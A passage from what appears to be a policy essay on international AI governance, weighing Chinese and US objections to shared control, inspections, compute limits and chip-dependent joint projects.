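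China's objections depend more on the details. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, accepts its inspections and uses it to press Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China. It could probably accept a common limit that it expected to reach, particularly if the United States had to stop there first. It would be much warier of the agency's inspectors, and it would have good reason to stay out if the chip embargo continued after the limit took effect. Beijing can praise shared control in speeches because nobody has yet proposed a body that could rule against Chinese companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

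The Trump administration objects to shared control and foreign inspection because it rejects international authority over AI in principle. The history of the Law of the Sea suggests that better terms might not be enough to win US acceptance even under another president. The administration would find a weak form of guaranteed access easiest to accept, because it already wants other countries to run on American AI. It could promise to supply friendly governments while keeping the option to stop.

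The joint projects are the only redesign that could begin without either government's consent, but they would still need American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The order that cut Europe off from Mythos lasted 19 days. A similar order on chips, issued while the partners were filling their data centers, would not have to last much longer to leave them a generation behind.
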